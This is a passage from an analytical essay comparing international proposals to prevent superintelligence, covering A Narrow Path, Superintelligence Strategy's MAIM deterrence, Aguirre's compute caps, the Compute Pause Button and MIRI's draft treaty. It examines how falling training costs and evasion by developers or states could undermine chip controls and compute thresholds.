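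Gus Docker, the interviewer, asked how countries that distrust each other would agree to this. Miotti pointed to the nuclear inspectorate, the ban on biological weapons and the rapid international rejection of human cloning. If cooperation failed, one country would have to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. Docker also raised the danger of authoritarian control over technology. Miotti replied that delay would increase that danger, because once dangerous models had spread to many people, only far more intrusive surveillance could contain them.

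### Where the 20 years come from

Miotti called the 20-year figure "essentially a forcing function". With a definite number, the authors have to ask whether their measures together would really stop superintelligence for that long, rather than settle for measures that help a little. They chose 20 years because institutions and new sciences take a long time to build, and because plans of this kind usually overrun. Miotti thought the work could take less time if it went fast, but knew people who considered even 20 years too short.

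The 20-year figure is thus an estimate of how much time people need, not of how long the controls can hold, and the plan's own forecast gives reason to doubt that they would hold that long. A Narrow Path forecast superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervened. The lower figure reflects statements by the heads of AI companies. Miotti explained the upper one as the case in which larger training runs help less, or scaling slows down, while better methods and other advances continue. A compute limit would deliberately create similar conditions. If better methods could still lead to superintelligence within 15 years, limiting compute is not enough for a 20-year halt, and the plan also has to slow the development of those methods or keep adjusting the controls to them.

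### What would hold back better methods

None of the four prohibitions stops people from looking for better methods. The ban on AI improving AI comes closest, but Miotti said that it deliberately leaves human researchers alone. The ban could prevent an intelligence explosion, which would be a major benefit, but at best it would return progress to the pace that people achieved by themselves. According to the older estimates, from years when people did nearly all of the research, the compute requirement halved every nine months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about a hundred million over 20 years.

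Unlike some other plans, *A Narrow Path* by design does not restrict research. This avoids the political difficulty of policing what scientists study, and the plan tries instead to control the systems that their discoveries make possible. *The Closing Window*, by contrast, treats limits on research that raises general AI capabilities as a key element of any regime based on compute thresholds. Barnett and colleagues thought such limits might be necessary, depending on how capable AI had become. They rated a ban on specific lines of research as medium in readiness, meaning it needs significant work before governments could use it.

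The regulator can lower the compute thresholds. It can also test AI systems against remote workers, people who do their jobs entirely by computer. If a system outperforms them on the same tasks, the regulator treats it as though it had crossed a compute threshold, even if its training used very little compute. Miotti proposed this test specifically to catch breakthroughs in efficiency. It also covers models that gain ability by using more computing for each answer, which a limit on training compute misses.

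The test is a sensible addition, but it comes late. A regulator can only test a model that already exists, and by then its weights can leak. The regulator also has to know the model exists, which is least likely when a small developer stays below every threshold. And the test flags models at roughly human ability, the point at which Miotti himself expected AI to start accelerating its own development. Flagging models at a lower level of ability would give more warning but would bring many more ordinary products under the licensing rules.

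If these safeguards fail, the halt ends without anyone breaking the compute rules. A developer could legally train a model on a modest cluster and discover its abilities only afterward, perhaps after publishing the weights. The prohibitions would still make the model illegal, but if the weights were already public, the regulator would be trying to recall a model that anyone with a copy could run.

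### Would the plan work in China?

In June 2025, Apart Research and ControlAI held an event at which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One entry, published by Apart Research (2025), found the rules on AI capabilities technically unsound and the incentives for states too weak. It proposed a moratorium on general AI and oversight that begins with chip manufacturing, but conceded that even these changes could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

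Another participant asked how Phase 0 would work in China's political system. The plan requires national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". In China, regulators face pressure from the central government, local governments and the companies those governments support. Enforcement of existing AI rules comes in uneven campaigns that follow the state's priorities. A regulator might begin by overlooking one underreported training run and end up complicit in a project to build superintelligence.

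The critic suggested requiring competence, transparency and outside oversight instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works roughly this way. Its regulators belong to ministries under the Communist Party, but they work alongside international inspectors.

Local governments are the next weak point, because officials win promotion by delivering growth and investment. During the air pollution campaign that began in 2013, authorities in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent inspection teams. A province with a prized AI company or a cluster of data centers would have a similar motive to delay inspections. The international agency could place observers in the provinces and call their work technical assistance. Central inspections could also help again, but central control makes the whole arrangement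 depend on what Beijing wants.

Companies might also evade the thresholds on their own. In the critic's scenario, a laboratory trains several models on gray-market chips, keeping each below the threshold, and merges them into a far more capable system after the audit. The merging step is speculative, and a rule that adds up the compute of all the parts would in principle cover it. The critic's stronger evidence is that the Chinese model Kimi K2, like DeepSeek's models, was approaching the capabilities of much larger Western models with far less training compute, so a company may not need to cheat. The suggested remedies include saving copies of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors can check the developer's account of it, and using the Party committees inside technology companies as monitors.

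The critic expected states' incentives to be the greatest difficulty. A country that needs foreign chips risks losing them if it breaks the treaty, but this threat weakens as China learns to make its own. If the main supply-chain chokepoints hold only until about 2030, a 20-year halt that began in 2027 would have this leverage for about three years. *A Narrow Path* deals with defection by states in Phase 1, which the critic considered too late. The critic wanted the treaty to offer lasting benefits from the start, such as a senior role in GUARD, access to advanced chips with built-in controls and a share of the profits from safe AGI, along with sanctions for leaving.

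These incentives must also persuade Washington. The critic noted that the United States, which leads, may see little reason to sign a treaty that lets China catch up, and that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the larger obstacle. Two of the plan's authors, Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, gave feedback on the critique before it appeared. In its brief for American lawmakers, ControlAI presents the regulator as a way to protect national security and leaves out the treaty, so it is asking the United States to accept Phase 0 without assurance that China will do the same.

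## The chip controls in Superintelligence Strategy

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They sought to manage the rivalry between the United States and China without first needing a treaty, and expected the two powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The chip controls in their plan are meant instead to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

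### Deterrence for states, denial for terrorists

Superintelligence Strategy, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states have a strong reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it finishes. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them, and a country that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals could spy on the project, secretly degrade its training runs, hack its cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Each state knows this and so hesitates to start. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

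Threats of this kind work on governments that weigh consequences and have something to lose. Terrorists are less predictable, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes limiting what they can do instead of trying to influence their choices. This nonproliferation part of the plan covers chips, model weights and research secrets, and safeguards such as filters and identity checks on the AI services that companies offer to the public.

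Hendrycks has said that the chip controls focus on rogue states and non-state groups, although he thinks denying chips to powerful countries is also worth considering. Much of the plan's political appeal comes from this focus, because a great power gives up very little by keeping chips away from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure its loose uranium and chemical weapons out of self-interest, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that China would guard its AI chips for a similar reason.

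In the smuggling example in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a company in Singapore buys chips under a valid license and illegally reroutes them to China. China has good reason to keep chips from terrorists but no reason to help enforce a rule against itself. Since the same licenses and inspections would be used to keep chips from both terrorists and China, China may doubt that terrorism is the real concern.

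### What compute security requires

The authors want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is. They propose these measures:

- Sellers apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Firms with a good record can earn an exemption if they report every resale or relocation.
- More enforcement officers visit data centers to check that the chips on site match the declared inventory.
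- Tamper-evident cameras, like those that nuclear inspectors use, confirm that the chips stay there. Satellite images help to find undeclared sites.
- Officials verify that chips declared broken or obsolete are really out of use, so that nobody quietly resells them.
- Firmware, the code closest to the hardware, makes a chip report its location, seek periodic authorization or connect only to approved chips.

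The licensing could start quickly because it builds on existing export controls and the agency that runs them. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that firmware updates could add the other functions without a new chip design. It says the updates would leave fewer smuggled chips working, though their security would be imperfect.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose a training cap. Unlike *A Narrow Path*, it also opposes licensing AI developers, on the grounds that the best safeguards change every year and few agencies have the expertise to identify them. It would have the government test safeguards, and would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their AI to cause a catastrophe. Under this plan, a company could legally train a model of any size, and a superpower's largest project would be limited only by what its rivals were willing to tolerate.

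### Weights and the virologist red line

Terrorists gain much more from a trained model than from the chips to train one, and a single copy runs on too few chips for inspectors to find. Protecting model weights therefore matters more than tracking chips when the threat comes from small groups.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would limit access to model weights to the staff who need them. They worry about employees who believe that all AI should be open, and about researchers whom officials might pressure for secrets during a visit home. Companies could also announce, truthfully or not, that their models contain hidden back doors, to make thieves hesitate to use a stolen copy. Governments would allow stricter background checks and share intelligence with the companies, including about dismissed employees who posed a high security risk.

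*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes an international red line against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and users can remove the safeguards, train the model further on virology papers and find abilities that earlier tests missed. The paper cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, since engineered diseases can spread beyond anyone's control and threaten every country. It does not oppose publishing weights in general, but recommends that developers compare the costs and benefits of each release.

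Because the red line depends on what a model can do, it does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper, unlike a compute threshold. Enforcement still gets harder, because more developers become able to build a model that crosses the line. A few governments can supervise a few large companies, but one release by a small laboratory in a country that never signed would defeat the rule.

### Terrorist-proof or superpower-proof security

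Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers wanted American laboratories to be secure against China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would take years of extreme effort and would probably fail. They write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues would struggle to pass vetting for secret work. Dismissing them all would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. They call such measures "ineffective, self-destructive" and likely to raise the risk of escalation.

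Escalation is a risk because MAIM depends on rivals being able to see into a project and disrupt it. A laboratory that China could no longer spy on might look like the start of a bid for dominance. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should advise against SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

Hendrycks has named SL3 or SL4 as the more important goal. That is much more achievable, since the leading companies had reached roughly SL3 by 2026. But the plan also calls for containing rogue states, and the companies would need at least SL4 to keep out North Korea's hackers.

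*Superintelligence Strategy* considers publicly releasing a model's weights more dangerous than a superpower stealing them, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. This is reasonable as long as the superpower guards the stolen weights. Otherwise, a terrorist group or a rogue state could steal them from it.

The two sides also disagree about the value of a lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two to use for safety work, which theft would erase. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence before it succeeds. If they did, better security would make the confrontation more dangerous without preserving the lead. This argument depends on China being willing and able to sabotage the American effort.

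### How long the chip controls have to work

The standoff between states in *Superintelligence Strategy* is not meant to last for decades. The hope is that it leads to inspections, and eventually to a slow, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of the plan, says that MAIM has to hold only "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. The controls against terrorists have no such end point, because terrorists will still exist after the superpowers reach an agreement.

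The case for controlling chips depends on compute remaining the dominant input to AI. As evidence, *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's training compute and its performance on standard benchmarks. The paper's chart, which covers models trained with roughly 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, gives 96.5 percent.

A correlation this high shows that developers with more compute usually have better models, but not that a given ability will always need the same amount of compute. If better methods helped every developer equally, the correlation would stay just as strong while the compute needed for that ability fell. If it fell threefold each year, the performance at the top of the chart would need only the compute at the bottom after about 6.3 years. Newer models also tend to use more compute and better methods, so part of the correlation may reflect the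 better methods.

The evidence therefore supports a relative limit much better than an absolute one. The best argument for the plan is that a group with few chips will probably stay behind a government with many, and the government could use its better AI to prepare defenses before malicious groups can use weaker models to cause harm. But a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous even when a government has a more capable one, unless vaccines and other defenses are ready.

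Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect the controls to get stronger as owners replace old chips with ones that have better built-in security. Replacement will raise the secure share of the world's stock, but the old chips still in use will become more useful as methods improve. Suppose a fifth of the unsecured chips go out of use each year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold. After a year, the remaining chips could do 2.4 times as much as the whole unsecured stock could before. At that rate of improvement, governments would have to retire or secure more than two thirds of the unsecured stock each year to reduce the danger. Firmware updates could help with chips already sold, but the owners who most need watching have the least reason to install them.

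None of the nine questions in the appendix concerns the falling cost of training. The closest is a question on terrorism, where Superintelligence Strategy concedes that nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense" and says that it gives governments time to build more durable ones. The main text mentions AI that needs "fewer computational resources", but places it in the far future, when AI systems might help to inspect data centers.

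The appendix also proposes to measure success by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown. If that number stayed at 10,000 for three years while the number of chips needed for a given task fell threefold each year, those 10,000 chips could by then do work that had previously taken 270,000, even though the count would not have changed.

### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are physical goods made through difficult industrial processes, and officials can count them. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because designers can build in locks and location reporting.

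The main difference between uranium and compute is that physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs. Skilled designers can reduce that amount only within limits, so inspectors can keep looking for roughly the same quantity for decades. No known law sets a comparable minimum for the compute behind a given AI ability. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell threefold each year, as compute requirements might, a bomb that takes 50 kilograms today would take less than 2 kilograms in three years.

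However, uranium has become easier to enrich. Gas centrifuges do the same work as the enormous early American plants with a small fraction of the electricity and in much smaller buildings, which makes a secret program cheaper and easier to hide. Controls can remain useful as a technology gets cheaper, as nuclear controls did, although they had to cover centrifuge parts and know-how as well as uranium.

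Better chips are like better centrifuges in that both produce more from the same money and power. Better training methods, which have no close nuclear equivalent, reduce the amount of computing a developer needs, so AI controls have to deal with both changes at once.

Chips also differ from uranium because a smuggler can make up for a shortage by running them longer. A tenth of the usual number of chips can train the same model in ten times the time, if the chips have enough memory, whereas a tenth of the uranium needed for a bomb cannot make one however long the smuggler waits. The chips can then be reused to train the next model, while a bomb uses up its material. Anyone with the finished weights can also copy them at almost no cost.

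### Hidden and small projects

Falling costs also threaten MAIM, because a state can sabotage only the projects it has found. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists a clear red line, a nuclear attack, first among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. Progress toward superintelligence has no equally obvious event. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold when a rival approaches it.

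AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out the objection in the most detail. Spies can count chips and data centers, but breakthroughs in algorithms, model design or learning from less data may matter as much and are harder to see. A sudden advance might leave too little time to react. Many laboratories, some with several sites, are difficult to watch at once. The spying that MAIM requires can also raise tensions, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can steal its methods.

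The main example of a missed advance is R1, DeepSeek's low-cost reasoning model, whose release in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. A state may lose the contest if it misses such an advance, or attack without cause if it mistakes a new cloud service for a superintelligence project. AI Frontiers also criticizes Superintelligence Strategy for relying on AI inspectors that do not yet exist and might arrive only after a rival has passed the critical point.

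The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a state can hide a large project. It employed about 40,000 people while the Soviet Union was a party to the treaty banning such weapons, and Western intelligence underestimated its size about tenfold until defectors revealed it. An AI project that automates much of its own research would need far fewer people.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* circular. The threat of sabotage is expected to make rivals accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it can't see without those inspections. MIRI also considers automated AI research too late a red line, because ordinary AI-assisted programming gradually becomes automated research. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged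 Iran's enrichment program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. MIRI suggests an earlier red line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which are easier to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which do not depend on retaliation. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line, as the threat of retaliation for a major cyberattack already does. They say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. Inspections could also make earlier red lines enforceable.

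The reply shows that MAIM is no worse than an uncontrolled race at detecting hidden projects, but it is weaker evidence that MAIM would find a small one. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. That is a good reason to expect the first superintelligence to come from a large, visible project, because better methods also help whoever owns the most chips.

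If deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works and the largest projects stop growing, smaller ones have time to catch up. Suppose the leaders agree to stop at models that take 100,000 H100s a month to train, using about 140 megawatts. If training efficiency triples every year, then after five years about 410 of the same chips could train such a model in a month, using about 0.6 megawatts. Spies would then have to detect much smaller projects than when the deal was made.

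Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM delays AI development by at least six months. The estimate multiplies a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China responds with effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. These probabilities are Delaney's own judgments, and multiplying them treats the three steps as largely independent. Delaney adds that even an established standoff would need good verification to last, because each side would otherwise be tempted to build superintelligence first in secret.

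RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient to disruption, whereas MAIM advises states not to harden their data centers. Greater resilience would make sabotage less tempting, but it would also remove the main restraint on a reckless project.

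### The multi-sovereign extension

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM, published online in 2026, is meant to address the problem of small projects. An international organization would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Every member state could monitor the work and help stop it through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by acting alone. Countries such as France and Britain could start the organization before the United States or China joined.

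This proposal gives falling costs much more weight than *Superintelligence Strategy* does. According to the proposal, better training methods and better use of finished models each make the same hardware about three times as effective every year, or roughly ten times combined. Members would therefore keep adjusting the thresholds above which nobody may build or run AI outside the shared facilities.

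Concentrating the chips makes the largest hidden project smaller, but the chips left outside would soon matter. If 1 percent of today's frontier computing power stayed outside and became ten times as effective each year, it would match all of today's frontier computing power in two years. The organization would therefore have to find nearly every large cluster and keep lowering its thresholds. States would also have to place their most valuable computers under international control, a much greater concession than keeping chips away from terrorists.

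## Keep the Future Human and the Compute Pause Button

The controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* are meant to keep chips with approved owners, who could then train a model of any size. Two other plans from 2025 would limit what even approved owners may do, and would use the chips to help enforce the limit. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, set out the first in March in "How to not build AGI", the policy chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. In June, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) described a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop dangerous training runs.

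### A limit on training and a limit on speed

Aguirre proposed capping the computation used to produce any AI output at 10^27 operations and the speed of any AI system at 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s to a regulator. A training run of 10^27 operations would take a million H100s about a month, and was more computation than anyone had used for a model when the essay appeared. The speed cap equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

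Aguirre wanted a speed cap because a training cap limits how capable one model can be, but not how many copies of it work together. In Aguirre's view, many expert-level systems that run in parallel at high speed and share what they learn would probably amount to a superintelligence. They would also be hard to supervise. Aguirre compared the person in charge to a chief executive whose entire staff works 100 times faster. Another advantage of a speed cap is that it applies to a model however little compute the developer used to train it.

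The cap is high, though. A model performs roughly two operations per weight to produce a token (a word or part of a word). If it uses a trillion weights for each token, the cap allows up to 50 million tokens a second. If a person thinks at about ten tokens a second, that matches the output of five million people, and a system with that capacity may already be the kind Aguirre fears.

The scope of the speed cap is also not entirely clear. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define speed as the computing that goes into the next output, divided by the time it takes. For a single model running steadily, they approximate this by the speed of the whole cluster. But a chatbot company may be running a million independent conversations at once. The definition suggests counting each conversation separately, while the approximation adds them together, which would limit how many customers the company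 could serve. Counting them separately seems closer to Aguirre's purpose, but inspectors would then need a way to check that the copies of the model are working independently.

### Counting the compute behind a model

Aguirre's method counts every earlier computation that could have changed an output, including data preparation and the training of any other model that supplied some of the data.

| Step | Operations in this step | Total that counts |
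|---|---|---|
| A company trains a large model on text written by people | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| The large model writes training data for a small one | 1 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 |
| The company trains the small model on that data | 0.5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| The company trains a successor on data from the small model | 3 × 10^26 | 10.5 × 10^26 |

The successor took 3 × 10^26 operations by the usual count, less than a third of the cap, but 1.05 × 10^27 by Aguirre's count, which makes it illegal. His method closes a loophole, since small models often need little compute to train only because they learn from larger ones.

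The compute count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, and it excludes trial models that people looked at and discarded. A company could therefore use any amount of computing to search for better methods, as long as people judged the results. If an AI system did the judging, its computing would seem to count, so the rule would discourage automated AI research without explicitly restricting it.

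Tracing the data would be difficult. Much new text on the web comes from chatbots, and read literally, the rule would add the training compute of every chatbot involved to the total of any developer who trained on that text. A company that trained on a rival's chatbot answers would not know the rival's total, although a regulator might. Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and work toward cryptographic proof attached to each output.

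The chapter applies the 10^27 limit to outputs, so the computation a model uses while running counts as well as its training. A system that ran at the speed cap and kept building on its own results would reach the limit in about 116 days. The appendixes apply the limit only to training, which is a much weaker rule for AI that works on one problem for months.

### Closing the gates

Aguirre describes the choice not to build AGI or superintelligence as closing a gate. The appendixes give an example of how governments could do this in four steps:

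1. The US government asks companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips not to start training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same, and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, a US agency registers all runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chipmakers must add controls so that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips.
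3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members impose the same requirements on their own chipmakers and restrict exports to countries that stay out.
4. The chips also report directly to the agency, and the members agree on caps that become law in each country.

This order lets the United States begin without China, and the first two steps would be useful even if the talks failed. But because the binding cap comes last, American companies would until then face only a request, which their government had threatened to withdraw. Because TSMC makes most of the chips, Taiwan would also have to take part in the third step, which would complicate any agreement with China.

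### The AI that would stay legal

Aguirre would leave most AI legal. The caps target superintelligence, because preventing AGI as well would require quite a low cap. For AGI, Aguirre relies on licensing and liability, which depend on an AI's autonomy, generality and intelligence (expert-level performance). AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert. Developers would not need permission to train any of these. A developer whose AI was strong in two of the properties would have to register it, pass independent audits and get a safety case approved before release. Aguirre defines AGI as AI strong in all three, and its developer would need approval before training began.

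The proposal allows so much because Aguirre expected people to get nearly all the benefits of AI from tools they control. AlphaFold, for example, used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Biologists with such tools would take longer to cure diseases than a superintelligence might, which Aguirre accepted as a real drawback. Aguirre also endorsed *A Narrow Path*, but thought its stricter prohibitions would take even more political will.

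Developers of AGI would be liable for any harm it caused, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that the AI was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it had used less computing than some threshold at least ten times below the caps. The compute exemption would go out of date quickly. If the computing needed to train a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that now takes 10^27 operations would take less than 10^26 after 2.1 years, and its developer could escape strict liability just by giving a credible estimate of the compute used. The licensing rules would still apply to the AI, because they depend on what it can do.

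### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote their paper at AI Safety Camp, a research program, to fit existing proposals into one system. They divide the controls into technical controls in the chips themselves, traceability controls that record where chips are and who uses them, and regulatory controls that limit how many chips companies may make and sell. Every control needs governance (someone who sets the rule), enforcement (a way to stop or punish violations) and verification (a way for others to check). They compare these three to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing.

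| Example | Governance | Enforcement | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: licenses for each chip | A regulator or treaty body sets a quota of operations | The chip slows or shuts down when the quota runs out | The owner must apply for each renewal |
| Traceability: a world register of chips | An international body decides which chips count | Governments deny export licenses to suspicious sellers | Inspectors compare the register with factory and customs records |
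| Regulatory: production quotas | Chip-making countries agree on yearly totals | Governments fine violators or cut off their supplies | Inspectors audit the factories |

The scheme is most useful for finding gaps, such as a register without penalties, which only records violations, or a quota without inspections, which depends on chipmakers' honesty. The scheme is less useful for judging how much each control would achieve, since a plan could have all three parts and still set its limit too high.

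Production quotas would go further than anything in Aguirre's plan. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare them to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances. Fewer new chips would mean less computing for secret projects as well as legal ones, and the limit would not depend on locks that an owner might break. The quotas would also make computing scarcer for hospitals, universities and other users of the same chips, and would not affect chips already in use.

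### Changing a limit after the chips are sold

Both plans allow governments to tighten a limit without replacing the chips. A chip would perform only as many operations as its current license permits, then stop until it receives a new one, a digitally signed message that the chip can verify. To lower the limit, the authority would issue licenses for fewer operations or refuse to renew some of them. An H100 in constant use performs about 10^21 operations a month. If each license covered that amount, a new limit would take about a month to reach every chip in constant use. Al Ramiah and colleagues favor licenses that can be delivered on physical media, so that data centers without an internet connection could also comply.

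A quota for each chip does not cap the total computation used to train a model, however. A million H100s, each with a month's license, could together reach 10^27 operations, so the authority also has to know which chips are working on the same model. Both plans include locks that let a chip connect only to an approved set of others. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such locks will stay effective, because Google DeepMind researchers showed in early 2025 that training can work with about a hundredth of the connection speed it used to need.

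A more thorough solution would place a secure processor beside each chip to attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many operations were used to produce it. Adding up the receipts would give a model's training compute and automate part of Aguirre's accounting. The total would leave out the compute used to produce a data set unless the data came with receipts too. These processors still need years of research.

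For chips already sold, PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a working page by the same team, proposes that governments list every company and data center that has AI chips and get them to install licensing firmware. Chips whose owners never installed it would have no limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want the governing body to approve later firmware updates so that none weakens the controls.

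Aguirre suggested that a license could require signatures from several governors. If it needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either country could tighten the limit alone by refusing to sign. That would be much faster than amending a treaty. It would also let each country shut down the other's data centers during an unrelated dispute, and perhaps neither would accept that.

### Cheaper methods under a high cap

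If a training cap is set above every existing model, developers can build larger models until they reach it, then keep improving their methods while the cap stays the same. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of 10^27 operations would match one of about 10^29 operations using 2025 methods. To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10^25, the level at which reporting now begins.

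Aguirre concedes in *Keep the Future Human* that if the most capable AI improved at this rate, a limit on computing "would not be a useful one for very long". MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges the same weakness in its own limits.

Faster chips create the opposite problem, because the 10^18 FLOP/s threshold will cover smaller and smaller businesses, and eventually perhaps single chips. It now covers clusters of about 1,000 H100s, or by Aguirre's estimate about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which cost around $5 million. If the cap and the threshold never changed, they would restrict more harmless users and stop fewer dangerous models each year.

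Aguirre responds that the numbers are only a starting point. Keep the Future Human would let the international agency lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. If computing stopped being a good measure of danger, governments would have to regulate by risk or ability instead. The best argument for the plan is that its institutions and chip controls could outlast the first cap. Once every large cluster needs permission to run, the agency can lower the cap without new hardware, and governments may find it easier to agree on a high cap that restricts them little at first.

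That decision could still be very hard to make. The agency would set the caps in discussion with its members, and it is unclear whether the agency could lower them if the United States or China objected. Because the cap applies to outputs, lowering it would also make it illegal to run existing models that had used more computing than the new cap allowed. Governments would have to either switch off products that millions of people relied on or exempt them, and an exemption would leave the most capable models in use.

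An earlier version of Aguirre's essay set lower caps, 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for speed, which is about the speed of ten H100s. The earlier speed cap applied to a single neural network and the later one to a whole system, so the two are not fully comparable. Aguirre has not changed the caps since March 2025. Keep the Future Human still gave 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s in June 2026, and the essay's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, listed compute caps among its four measures that August. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year, a model at the training cap in June 2026 could match one that would have needed about three times as much computing when the essay appeared.

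Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the number to a governing body, either international or made up of trusted countries, and have not revised their paper. PauseAI also proposes regulating the methods themselves. It points out that governments already ban some information, such as child sexual abuse images, and suggests enforcing a ban on dangerous AI software in the same way. But police can recognize such images, which have no legitimate use, whereas the same training method might improve a medical model or help someone build a superintelligence.

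## The training caps and chip inventory in MIRI's draft agreement

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It caps training at 10^24 FLOP, a level that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by the middle of that year. The cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, which he set above every model that existed in March 2025.

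Scher and colleagues start from the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure many experts give, would justify a worldwide halt. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

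The agreement revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book in September 2025. The two texts set the same numerical limits on training and chip clusters but give power to different bodies.

### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
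| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries then visit the site, check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list, and give written permission. Either country's inspectors can refuse. During the run, international staff can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities worry them. The book's treaty would let a developer go ahead if the international agency had not replied within 30 days. The agreement drops this rule, so an inspector can block a run by not responding.

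The count of training compute covers every process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Operations on 8-bit numbers count in full, so a developer cannot halve the total by using less precise arithmetic. The count leaves out compute used to generate training data, a loophole that Aguirre's method closes. Inspectors could close it in the monitored range, because the approved list can cover ways of generating data, but nobody checks training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

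The limits also apply to each run separately, and the draft does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward a single total. Ten runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would total almost 10^23 without any approval. A clause that adds them together would fix the wording, but inspectors would still have trouble enforcing it on computers they do not monitor.

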